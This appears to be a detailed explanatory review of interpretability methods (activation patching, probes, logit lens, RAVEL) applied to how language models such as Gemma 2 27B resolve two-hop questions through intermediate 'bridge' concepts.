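This result is reassuring for simple swaps, with important exceptions. The check detected 80% to 94% of the cases that relied on planted pathways with units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it detected at most 2.6%. It also did not cover pathways through attention. Swapping a whole residual-stream vector inserts a state that occurred naturally on another prompt, while swapping a single head's output mixes states from two prompts. The result therefore applies only partly to the experiments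 on Gemma, which is also a much larger model.

### Patching only part of a component

To find which part of an activation carries a concept, researchers often swap the activation along only one direction. Makelov and colleagues show how this can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have.

A small invented example has the same structure as theirs. A component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for Japan and −1 for the United States, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both countries. The component therefore outputs (1, 0) on the Japan prompt and (−1, 0) on the United States prompt, and it does not affect the model's choice between them.

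A patch along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase together, moves the United States state as far along the diagonal as the Japan state. This adds 1 to each number, turning (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the answer changes. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal carries the country, but the patch has activated a pathway that was dormant on both prompts. Replacing the whole output would have given (1, 0), leaving the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged.

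Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 that contributes very little to the task they were studying. Wu and colleagues object to calling such cases illusions, arguing that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In that test, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that the next layer ignores, and suspect an illusion if the patch then has a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues applied the test to a toy network that copies its input through one hidden unit. Swapping that unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. After the ignored part is removed, the output reaches only 1.8, so the test would reject the unit that does the copying. They also point out that the patches to GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

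Wu and colleagues may well be right about the test, but an automatic search can still pick out a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways, where the task was to choose between "he" and "she", and the search often found those pathways. With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted one. An automatic search selects whatever changes the answer, and a dormant pathway may be the easiest way to change it.

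Hong and colleagues replace the whole output of each head they patch, so their patch can't separate two directions within a head as the diagonal patch does. It could still separate two heads that normally cancel each other out, if it changes only one of them.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Some researchers go further and try to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, such as "find the country, then find its capital". In this approach, called causal abstraction, they look for a mapping under which changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same answer. The mapping can simply assign certain neurons to each step, or it can be a neural network itself.

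Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information in the input. In experiments, they used a flexible mapping to match an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary to untrained language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, yet the swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, so the match evidently came from the mapping.

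Requiring the mapping to be linear avoids the problem by ruling out most of this flexibility. Wu and colleagues also recommend learning a mapping from many examples and testing it on new ones. This is sensible but not enough for a very flexible mapping, because Sutter and colleagues measured their 100% on held-out examples.

Hong and colleagues copy a head's output exactly instead of learning a mapping, so they had nothing to tune to produce "Tokyo". But they choose which heads to report from about 750 pairs, and the best of 750 scores will be somewhat inflated. Testing the chosen heads on combinations of source and answer that were not used to choose them guards against this. The same pair of heads has a strong effect across many such combinations, which counts in their favour.

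## How is the separation of concepts inside a model measured?

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a concept such as the country. Other measures describe how the model represents it. They can show that activations for Italy differ from those for Spain, or that the country can be calculated from an activation with a simple formula. Because these measures don't change anything in the model, they can't show that the country affects the answer. The strictest tests combine both approaches by changing one concept and checking that the others stay the same.

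### Comparing activations

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

> cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds the results. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues used cosine similarity to see what an attention head distinguishes. They recorded the head's output at the final comma of 120 prompts about Italy or Spain, with ten prompts for each combination of country, source type and kind of answer, and compared the outputs for every pair of prompts. The worked examples came from randomly chosen countries, so that two prompts about Italy wouldn't produce similar outputs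 just because their examples matched.

If an attention head represents the country, its outputs on two prompts about Italy should be similar, even if one prompt gives a city and asks for the capital and the other gives a university and asks for the telephone code. The separation score summarizes this as the average output similarity for pairs of prompts about the same country minus the average for pairs about different countries.

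Suppose a head's output consists of only three numbers (all invented):

| Prompt | Head's output |
| --- | --- |
| Italy, capital | (5, 2, 1) |
| Italy, telephone code | (5, 2, −1) |
| Spain, capital | (5, −2, 1) |
| Spain, telephone code | (5, −2, −1) |

Every vector has length √30. The dot product of the two Italian vectors is 25 + 4 − 1 = 28, so their similarity is 28/30, or 0.93. The Spanish pair has the same similarity. Vectors for different countries have a similarity of 0.73 if their prompts ask for the same kind of answer and 0.67 if they don't, for an average of 0.70. The separation score is 0.93 − 0.70 = 0.23.

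### Subtracting what all the prompts share

The score is only 0.23, even though the second number identifies the country perfectly, because the first number is 5 on every prompt. The first number might indicate that the prompt is a list of pairs, for example. It has nothing to do with the country, but it makes all the vectors point in roughly the same direction.

Subtracting the average of the four vectors, (5, 0, 0), removes this shared part. For example, the first vector becomes (0, 2, 1). The same-country similarity is now 0.6 and the different-country average is −0.8, so the separation score rises to 1.4, even though the head carries the same information as before.

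The average has to come from a balanced set of prompts. If most of them were about Italy, the average would point partly toward Italy, and subtracting it would remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. The highest possible score depends on the number of countries. The directions for two countries can be opposite, which gives a score of 2, but forty directions can't all be opposite one another, so the maximum is just over 1.

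The main text of the 2025 paper by Hong and colleagues doesn't mention subtracting an average. Similarities calculated without this step can still show which prompts cluster together, but using them to compare models is risky. A small model whose heads have a larger shared component would get a lower separation score than a large model, even if it distinguished countries equally well.

### What entanglement looks like

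The separation score can also hide what a head is doing. Here are similarities for three imaginary heads:

| Pair of prompts | Country head | Answer-type head | Finished-answer head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same country, same kind of answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same country, different kind of answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Different country, same kind of answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Different country, different kind of answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

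The finished-answer head might carry "Rome" or "39". On a set of prompts like the one for Italy and Spain, it would still get a separation score of about 0.4, because about half of the same-country pairs also ask for the same kind of answer. Scoring only the pairs that ask for different kinds of answer lowers its score to 0, while the country head's score stays at 0.8.

Outputs can also cluster by source type, with cities together and universities together, regardless of country. That would suggest that the head mainly encodes the final item's type.

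Averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap. Suppose same-country pairs have an average similarity of 0.7 and different-country pairs 0.5. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a same-country pair will be more similar than a different-country pair over 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this falls to about 68%. Hong and colleagues plot the two distributions as histograms, so any overlap is visible.

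For heads that seem to carry the kind of answer, they also shuffle the answers in the worked examples as a control, so that cities no longer match their capitals but every answer is still a capital. If a head's output stays much the same, it probably carries "capital" and not the relation between a city and its capital.

Even a clear separation doesn't show that the model uses the concept. When the prompt has very few worked examples, the main bridge heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma separate countries noticeably, but patching those heads has little effect on the answer.

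### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. It takes in an activation h and computes a score for each possible country c:

> score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

Training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c, and the probe predicts the country with the highest score. In the three-number example, the weights for Italy could be (0, 1, 0), so the shared component doesn't affect Italy's score. A probe can therefore detect a concept that makes up only a small part of an activation, which cosine similarity could easily miss.

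The main risk is that the probe learns something the model hasn't computed. If an activation identifies Oshawa, a probe with thousands of weights might learn from its training labels to map Oshawa to Canada. It would then output "Canada" even if the model had represented only the city. Testing the probe on cities that were absent from its training data guards against this.

A probe can also read information that the model never uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case in which a probe could read a prompt's moral framing from a model's activations, although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Conversely, a linear probe can miss a concept that the model uses if no weighted sum of the activations reveals it, as would happen if a country were encoded in whether two activations have the same sign.

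Hong and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer transformer to infer from examples what number to add, and then used probes on it. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," it should add 4 and answer 6. The probes could recover the added number from the output of the second attention layer, but the answer only from the MLP block after it. The paper presents this as causal evidence, which is too strong because a probe doesn't change anything in the model.

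A further experiment does provide causal evidence. The researchers averaged the attention outputs for the smallest added number and for the largest, then inserted blends of the two averages. The model's answers shifted toward the numbers in between, and the expected answer was nearly always among its top three.

### Reading activations as words

The logit lens needs no training. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

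> logits at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ, and W_U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into logits. The result ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer, and "Canada" might rise toward the top at an earlier layer than "Ottawa" does.

Khandelwal and Pavlick turn these rankings into reciprocal ranks. A word ranked first scores 1, a word ranked second scores 0.5 and a word ranked thousandth scores 0.001. They use the bridge's highest score at any layer as a rough measure of whether the model represented it.

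The method works only if the intermediate layers store a concept in a form the output layer can decode. They often don't, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes this failure as well documented at middle layers, where a bridge would probably appear. A model could represent Canada in a direction that has little to do with producing the word "Canada", and later layers could still use it to find the capital. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

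*LatentLens* (2026) points out that the vocabulary also limits the lens, because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. If a model splits "New Zealand" into two tokens, the lens might show only "New", which could equally be the start of "New York".

One remedy is the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's activations before the output layer. But researchers train it to match the model's final predictions, so it may be better at revealing the developing answer than the bridge. As with a probe, its results could also partly reflect its own training rather than the model's activations.

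The logit lens can also suggest a bridge where there is none. "Oshawa, Canada" is a common phrase, so "Canada" may rank highly at the comma as a possible next word, even if the model isn't using it to find Ottawa. Khandelwal and Pavlick put the question and the answer on separate, labelled lines, which should make this less likely.

They check their results with a token-identity patchscope. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes patchscopes as inserting an activation into a separate prompt so that the model can express its content in words. The token-identity version uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →". The researcher replaces the activation at "x" with the one under study and takes the model's next word as the reading. This can work even when the activation's format doesn't suit the output layer, because the activation passes through further layers first.

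The further layers could also compute a concept that the original run never did. For example, they might compute "Canada" from an inserted activation that represents Oshawa. Conversely, the method could miss a concept that the activation represents if the further layers can't interpret the activation. Khandelwal and Pavlick get similar results from both methods, so the results are less likely to be due to a quirk of either one. Neither method shows that the model used the bridge, so they also ran interventions.

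### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

RAVEL, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, scores swaps like the earlier one between Tokyo and Paris, where the aim is to change only the continent. Three scores describe the result:

> Cause = share of continent questions for which the model now gives Tokyo's continent
>
> Iso = share of questions about other attributes for which the model still gives the answer for Paris
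>
> Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Copying too much raises Cause and lowers Iso, and copying too little does the reverse. A patch that did nothing would score close to 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, giving a Disentangle score of about 50%, which a useful method has to beat.

Several methods did not fully separate attributes in Llama 2 7B when tested on cities, people and other items absent from the training data. Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%. Swapping the directions found by a type of linear probe scored 48.8%, so directions that reveal an attribute can work poorly for changing it. Sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation with a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once, scored 48.6%. Distributed alignment search scored 56.5%, and Huang and colleagues raised this to 60.1% by also training it to leave other attributes unchanged.

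Attributes also became easier to separate at later layers. In a 32-layer model, Iso for the country of a city rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

The version of this test in *MIB* covers the continent, country and language of cities. Half of its questions ask about the attribute that the patch should change. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later entries, and Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, add another method and a comparison with randomly chosen directions. These are the percentages of correct outcomes for Llama 3.1 8B, at the best layer for each method:

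| What the patch replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| The whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Directions from Muratore and Mathis's method | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Features from the best 2025 shared-task entry | 89 | 79 | 79 |

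Random directions do better on continents probably because two cities are often on the same continent, in which case the right answer doesn't change. Distributed alignment search beats random directions by 21 points for the continent but only 13 for the country, the bridge in the Oshawa puzzle. On Gemma 2 2B, it scores 67% for the country, and random directions again score 51%. So the smaller model does no worse here, although the two models come from different families.

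The shared-task entry adds a nonlinear function to distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods can find features that the model doesn't have, and call for more controls. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about their own method, which uses a second neural network to choose where and what to swap. The method had the best RAVEL results for Llama 3 8B when they published it.

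Even when the learned directions are linear, a strong effect from patching them can be misleading. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. Suppose patching the whole activation shifts the model's preference by 4 units, while patching a learned part shifts it by 10. Patching the remaining part must shift it by about −6. The learned part has the larger effect because patching it alone leaves out the remaining part, which would push the other way.

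Distributed alignment search usually trains for the strongest possible effect, so it tends to select such parts. On CausalGym, another benchmark, its median score is two to three times that of a whole-vector patch. In their own experiments, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect that the network itself produces, and most of the excess disappeared. It would therefore make sense to compare a method's Cause score on RAVEL with that of a whole-vector patch on the same questions.

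A low Iso score can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried. But if a model works out the language of Paris from the fact that Paris is in France, changing the country should change the language too, and the low score would be a sign of two-hop reasoning.

Likewise, in the Oshawa puzzle, a patch that replaces Canada with Japan should change both the capital and the telephone code, and only the kind of answer should stay the same. The type-corrected answer tests for this, so it is a better test of a bridge than requiring every other attribute of the city to stay fixed.

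## How does a 27-billion-parameter model get from the query to the answer?

According to *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, when the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 continues "Oshawa," with "Ottawa", a few attention heads carry information about the country to the final comma. The most influential of these heads are near the middle of the network. Other heads, mostly in later layers, supply the information that the answer should be a capital. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the evidence for the second is weaker, and the experiments don't identify the component that combines "Canada" and "capital" to produce "Ottawa".

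### The puzzles

Hong and colleagues built their puzzles from more than 40 countries. For each country they used at least ten cities, ten universities and ten famous landmarks, which gives over 400 possible sources of each type. The target is either the country's capital or its telephone code, so there are six kinds of puzzle, such as city to capital or landmark to code.

ChatGPT generated the raw lists, and the researchers corrected them by hand. ChatGPT sometimes added a city or state to a landmark's name, and the researchers removed these additions so that a landmark prompt wouldn't also be a city prompt. They couldn't do this for names like "University of California, Berkeley".

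Hong and colleagues measured accuracy with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 examples in the prompt. The model needed more examples than for one-hop questions, but with 20 it was highly accurate.

### The heads that carry the country

Hong and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at the final comma, two heads at a time, and only a few pairs moved the answer toward the other prompt's country. Heads 30 and 31 in layer 24, just past the middle of the model's 46 layers, had the strongest effect. Heads 22 and 23 in layer 35 also had a strong effect. These are bridge heads, meaning heads whose output carries the bridge and affects the answer.

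The 73% and 40% figures given earlier come from the layer-24 pair alone. The alternative prompts paired universities with telephone codes, and the normal prompts paired cities with capitals. If the pair really carries the country, it should have a similar effect whatever the two prompts look like. The researchers therefore tested all twelve combinations in which both the type of source and the type of answer change. For five of the six that end in a capital, they give the share of cases in which the type-corrected answer reached the top ten:

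| Patched from | Patched into | Heads replaced | In the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University to code | City to capital | Layer 24 | At least 73% |
| University to code | Landmark to capital | Layer 24 | About 69% |
| City to code | Landmark to capital | Layer 24 | About 66% |
| City to code | University to capital | Layers 24 and 35 | About 64% |
| Landmark to code | University to capital | Layers 24 and 35 | About 59% |

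The best-known figure is the highest of the five, but even the lowest is a large effect. In the fourth row, for example, the type-corrected capital mostly ranked between 100th and 100,000th before the patch. Answers to university prompts were the hardest to change, even when the layer-35 pair was also replaced. Many university names contain a place name, so perhaps other heads kept supplying the original country.

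In the remaining transfers, the answer is a telephone code. When both pairs were replaced, patching from city-to-capital prompts into university-to-code prompts ranked the other country's code first about 60% of the time. This looks better than the results for capitals, but those are safer evidence because codes may be an easier target. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so Japan's 81 and China's 86 begin with the same token. If the ranking considers only the first token, a patch that moved the answer to China would count as a success for Japan, and a place in the top ten would mean very little because only nine digits can begin a country's code.

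The outputs of the layer-24 pair are some evidence that the heads carry the country and not just the source's name. On the 120 prompts about Italy and Spain, the outputs were similar whenever the country matched, across all three types of source and both types of answer. If the heads only copied names, their outputs for an Italian landmark and an Italian university would probably be less similar. However, the comparison covers only two countries, and some Italian names may resemble each other, which could also make the outputs similar.

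The experiments don't show whether these heads work out the country themselves, as Hong and colleagues suggest by describing them as "resolving" the bridge, or only copy a country that earlier layers have already computed. Patching at the source position as well would help settle this.

### Strengthening the patch

Multiplying the patched output by a constant usually helped most when the constant was around 2, but the benefit varied between transfers. The constant made little difference when patching from city-to-capital prompts into landmark-to-code or university-to-code prompts. Results declined above 1.5 when patching from university-to-capital into landmark-to-code prompts. When patching from university-to-capital into city-to-code prompts, the type-corrected answer came first about 50% of the time with a constant of 2, but only slightly over 40% of the time with a constant of 4.

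Doubling probably helps because the other heads are still processing the original prompt. If some of them also supply "the United States", they counteract a patch that supplies "Japan", and a stronger patch can outweigh them. The country would then reach the comma by more routes than the one or two pairs in the patch. Multiplying by 4 probably pushes the output so far outside its usual range that it starts to disrupt later layers.

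### Could the patch contain a finished capital?

The patching results have another possible explanation. On a prompt that ends with "University of Tokyo" and asks for a telephone code, the layer-24 heads might already carry "Tokyo" as well. The patch would then insert the capital directly, and the model wouldn't need to combine anything.

To check this, Hong and colleagues compared the model's confidence in two answers to the same prompt. Both answers were for the right country, but only one was of the right type. The model was clearly more confident in that one and had almost no confidence in the other. This comparison measures the model's final output, not what an attention head carries partway through.

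The transfers in the opposite direction are a better reply. Patching from capital prompts into code prompts also works, and it uses the same heads. If the heads were carrying ready-made answers, they would have to carry capitals on prompts that ask for codes, and codes on prompts that ask for capitals. It is simpler to suppose that they carry the country in both cases. (The reply would be stronger if codes were not such an easy target.)

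A more direct test would apply the model's output layer to what the heads add to the residual stream and check whether "Japan" or "Tokyo" ranks higher. This might fail for the same reasons the logit lens often does, but a high rank for "Tokyo" would be a serious problem for the two-stage account.

### The heads that carry the kind of answer

To find the second stage, Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the kind of answer. Both prompts list the same landmarks in the same order, but one pairs them with capitals and the other with telephone codes. Because the country is the same in both, a head that carries only the country should score close to zero. They ran this search only for landmarks because computing time was limited.

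The highest-scoring heads, called output-concept heads, were mostly in the deeper layers. The patch alone can't show whether such a head carries "capital" or a complete answer like "Rome", because swapping either could change the model's answer from Rome to 39. The similarity of a head's outputs across questions is more informative. For the strongest heads, it depended mainly on the kind of answer and hardly at all on the country, the type of source or the landmark. A head that carried "Rome" would have produced a different output for Spain.

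On the shuffled prompts described earlier, which might begin "Sydney, Paris. Nantes, Canberra.", the heads' outputs were very similar to those on ordinary capital prompts, and the same was true for codes. So the heads respond to the kind of answer, whether or not the examples make sense.

These tests don't show how specific that kind is. A head that only distinguished words from digits would pass all of them, because a capital is a place name and a telephone code is a number. So would a head that represented "city" but not "capital". Adding puzzles whose answer is the country's largest city would show whether the heads distinguish that city from the capital, which is necessary for choosing between Sydney and Canberra.

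The information about the kind of answer has to come from the examples. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 collects this information on five other in-context tasks. The smaller model first processes the examples in context, in its lower layers, and then combines them. A similar process may supply the output-concept heads in the larger model, but this would need to be tested separately.

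### Where does the model look up the capital?

Once the model has represented both "Canada" and "capital", it still has to retrieve "Ottawa". The patching results suggest that this happens after layer 24. A patch in that layer doesn't affect anything before it, so if the heads insert only "Japan", a later component must turn it into "Tokyo". The model must therefore be able to retrieve Japan's capital in its second half, which meets the condition that Balesni and colleagues give for two-hop recall.

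Hong and colleagues also patched the MLPs at the final comma and found weaker effects than for the attention heads, although researchers have usually found stored facts in MLP blocks. The MLPs that did have some effect came after layer 24, the obvious place to look for such facts, but their outputs differed mainly by the kind of answer, with little sign of the country.

This doesn't rule out the MLPs, because the test gives high scores to components that carry the bridge and could easily miss one that retrieves the answer. If an MLP block does the lookup, it would produce 81 on the University of Tokyo prompt, where the answer is a code. Copying that output into the Chicago prompt wouldn't raise "Tokyo", the answer used for scoring. It might lower "Washington", but that would give the block only a moderate score.

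Several blocks might also perform the lookup together. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest that patching them one at a time could then understate their importance. A better search for the lookup would use two prompts that ask for the capitals of different countries, and would patch the later MLPs in groups.

### More examples make the country matter more

The layer-24 pair has much less influence when the prompt contains few examples. With 2 examples, the type-corrected capital ranked around 1,000th or worse in 30% of cases after patching from university-to-code into city-to-capital prompts. With 20 examples, that capital ranked outside the top ten in at most 27% of cases. The model's accuracy also rose with the number of examples.

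With more examples, the outputs for prompts about the same country became more similar, while the average similarity between outputs for different countries fell toward 0.2. The two similarity distributions overlapped less and less.

The heads already separate countries noticeably at a stage when patching them has little effect. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't yet "realize" how to use this part of the network. Put more plainly, the country is available at the comma, but the rest of the model isn't yet set up to derive a capital from it. With two examples the pattern is ambiguous, so a patch that successfully inserts "Japan" may just make the model favour "Japan" itself, or another Japanese city. If so, the score is low because the examples haven't established that the answer should be a capital, not because the bridge is weak.

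The heads may supply the country regardless of the puzzle, because phrases like "Oshawa, Canada" are so common. The examples would then mainly determine what the model does with the country. This is my best guess about the result, and it would be easy to test by recording the same heads on ordinary sentences without examples.

### Products, founders and headquarters

Hong and colleagues also tested puzzles in which the bridge is a company. For example, the iPhone leads to Apple, and Apple leads to its founder or the city of its headquarters. They used 36 well-known companies and removed products whose names contain the company's name. With 16 examples per prompt, the model answered 73.5% of product-to-founder puzzles correctly, 80.7% of product-to-headquarters puzzles and 88.6% of founder-to-headquarters puzzles.

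These scores are lower than those for geography, partly because the facts are more obscure. People often write about Gatorade without mentioning PepsiCo. The answer key also accepts only one headquarters per company, sometimes an old one, so the true accuracy is probably a little higher.

The six pairs of heads with the strongest effects make up 0.8% of the model's heads. They are the layer-24 and layer-35 pairs from the geography puzzles, another pair in layer 24, one in layer 22 and two in layer 28. The layer-24 pair from the geography puzzles therefore seems to do something more general than carry countries. It may carry whatever larger thing the source belongs to. The individual heads separated companies less clearly than they had separated countries, and replacing all six pairs together had a somewhat weaker effect than the patches had on the geography puzzles.

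The company experiments also have a weakness that the geography ones don't. In one of them, the alternative prompt goes from product to founder and the normal prompt from founder to headquarters. Suppose the alternative prompt ends with "iPhone" and the normal one with "Bill Gates". The type-corrected answer is Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters. But if the patch carried only "Steve Jobs", the finished answer to the alternative prompt, the later layers might still go from Jobs to Cupertino, because the normal prompt maps founders to headquarters. The experiment would then appear to show that the patch carried Apple.

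The other company experiment has the same problem, with a product as the finished answer. This is probably not the main explanation, because the later layers would have to do a lot of computation. Still, the company results are weaker evidence for a separate bridge than the geography results.

### Do larger models from other families have bridge heads?

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for similar heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both more than twice the size of Gemma. They used stated-relation questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. One example is the capital of the country of Rod Laver's nationality, where the bridge is Australia and the answer is Canberra. They kept a question only if the model had learned both facts and could not answer it with either the source or the first relation left out.

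They estimated how much each head matters for three questions: the first hop, the combined question, and the second hop with the bridge supplied. The score for each head is

> score = z(first hop) + z(combined question) − z(second hop)

where z puts the three estimates on a common scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to find Australia, but not when the question already mentions Australia. The researchers then removed each high-scoring head in turn, by replacing its output with an average, and kept those whose removal made the right answer less likely.

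This left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that were important in all five languages, or 1.4% and 0.8% of each model's 5,120 heads. These proportions are close to the 0.8% in Gemma's company puzzles, though the thresholds differ and are partly arbitrary. The depth of the heads varies more. Both models have 80 layers, but Llama's bridge heads, including a smaller number specific to one language, cluster in layers 14 to 38, and Qwen's mainly in layers 47 to 57. So the bridge doesn't seem to have to arrive by a fixed fraction of the network's depth.

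Removing all the shared heads at once reduced the probability of the right answer to between about 13% and 43% of its previous level, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at about 95% or more. The difference is partly because Kim and colleagues had selected heads whose removal does harm.

This problem affects a second experiment less. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the shared heads. This corrected 37% to 52% of the failures in Llama, depending on the language, and 12% to 35% in Qwen. Doubling random heads corrected on average about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. The shared heads evidently carried useful information that had too little influence on the answer.

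It is less certain that the information is the bridge. Kim and colleagues tried to read the bridge with a patchscope only for the language-specific heads, and they inserted the whole layer's hidden state, which contains much more than one head's output. A head passed if one reading succeeded. For the shared heads, the evidence is the score, and heads rank in almost the same order if the score uses only the combined question, so some of these heads could simply be useful for answering questions. The study supports the idea that few heads are needed, but it tests less directly than the Gemma experiments whether those heads carry the bridge separately from the kind of answer.

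### Does the bridge come first in other models?

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing facts in language models, gives some evidence about the order of the two stages. Zhao, He and colleagues examined attention heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on 100 two-hop cases. In one case, the model had to name the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football manager, is a citizen. The researchers replaced his name with Lionel Messi's, then restored the original activations one component at a time to see whether the model recovered the original answer.

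They did this for both the bridge, Portugal, and the final answer. Heads that mainly helped recover the bridge tended to come earlier than those that mainly helped recover the answer, as the two-stage account predicts. But many heads contributed to both, so the heads are only partly specialised.

Another limitation is that Zhao and colleagues measured the bridge with a separate prompt that asks only for the first hop. A head that helps the model name Portugal in response to that prompt may not supply Portugal when the model has to find the head of state. The result shows that the heads for the two questions tend to sit at different depths, but not that one set feeds the other.

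Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, tested the order differently, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 15 two-step tasks, each with five examples in the prompt. One task was to give the opposite of a word and capitalize it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The researchers stopped the model from attending to the examples from a chosen layer onward. When they started at a middle layer, the model often produced the result of only one step, such as "slow", but when they started at a later layer, it gave the complete answer. The model had apparently picked up the rule for the first step before the rule for the second.

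To see whether the two rules are separate, they averaged the residual stream over many two-step prompts and inserted this average into a prompt that required only one of the steps and contained no examples. The strength of the effect is

> strength = (accuracy with the patch − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

A value of 1 means the patch works as well as the examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.66, but scores varied widely. The patch from the opposites task scored 0.92 for finding opposites and only 0.24 for capitalizing. In a task that requires choosing the last word in a list and giving its first letter, the first step scored 0.29 and the second 1.01. So a model can represent one rule in a form that works alone while the other doesn't transfer well.

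The logit lens showed the same order, with the intermediate answer peaking in the middle layers and the final answer overtaking it a few layers later. This evidence is weaker for tasks where the two answers are nearly the same word, such as "slow" and "Slow". A model getting close to "Slow" might rank "slow" highly without treating it as a separate step. The geography puzzles are a stricter test because their answers, such as Canada and Ottawa, are much less alike.

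The depth of Gemma's bridge heads is not unusual either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support*, studied models inferring a concept from the prompt. They found that a shared set of directions for concepts emerges in the middle to late layers, that it keeps its structure across contexts, and that the models' predictions depend on it.

In translation, the order can be reversed. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched activations between translation prompts and could change the concept and the output language independently, the same kind of separation as between "Canada" and "capital". But the models encoded the output language at an earlier layer than the concept, so the form of the answer came before its content. Perhaps the order depends on which piece of information is easier to get. In the geography puzzles,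 "capital" is useless until the model has a country to apply it to, whereas a model that is translating can identify French as the output language before it identifies the word to translate.

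## When do models answer without forming the bridge concept?

Models seem to answer some kinds of two-hop question without forming a bridge that researchers can detect. So far, this depends more on the task than on model size, though the comparison covers only a narrow range of sizes. The usual tools can miss a bridge, so some apparent shortcuts may be two-step recall.

Most of the evidence comes from Khandelwal and Pavlick. They call a model's processing compositional if the bridge concept appears inside the network as the model computes the answer, and direct if it doesn't.

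### Looking for the bridge in eighteen tasks

The 18 tasks include recalling facts, translating, doing arithmetic and manipulating strings of letters. As in the accuracy tests, the prompts give only examples. The main analysis uses the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and only those items for which the model gets each single hop right. Khandelwal and Pavlick also excluded six tasks because the model got the combined answer right on fewer than ten items, which left twelve tasks.

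The researchers applied the logit lens at every position from the start of the source to the end of the prompt, and took the bridge's best rank across those positions at each layer. A country that the model forms at the city's name therefore counts even if it never reaches the final position, where Hong and colleagues did most of their patching. Some tasks have two possible bridges, and the researchers looked for both. For example, to add 100 to 922 and double the result, a model can add first and get 1022, or double first and get 1844.

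For correct answers, the source on average peaks first, then the bridge, then the answer, but tasks differ widely. When the model turns "bogus" into "auténtico", the English opposite, "authentic", typically peaks clearly before the Spanish word does. When it goes from a film such as *Cape Fear* to the birth year of the director (Martin Scorsese, 1942), the logit lens shows no sign of the director before the year appears. Even within "add a number, then double", whether the bridge is visible depends on whether the number is 10 or 100.

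Khandelwal and Pavlick measure the bridge concept's best reciprocal rank at any layer. In 82% of examples, it is either at least 0.5, meaning the bridge ranks first or second at some layer, or below 0.1, meaning it never reaches the top ten.

This figure is weaker evidence for two distinct routes than it seems. The scores in between cover only ranks three to ten in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Even if the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 88% of examples would fall outside that range. The differences between tasks are stronger evidence. Nearly every opposite-to-Spanish example has a visible bridge, and almost no film example does. But other tasks, such as adding 100 and doubling, have scores across the whole range.

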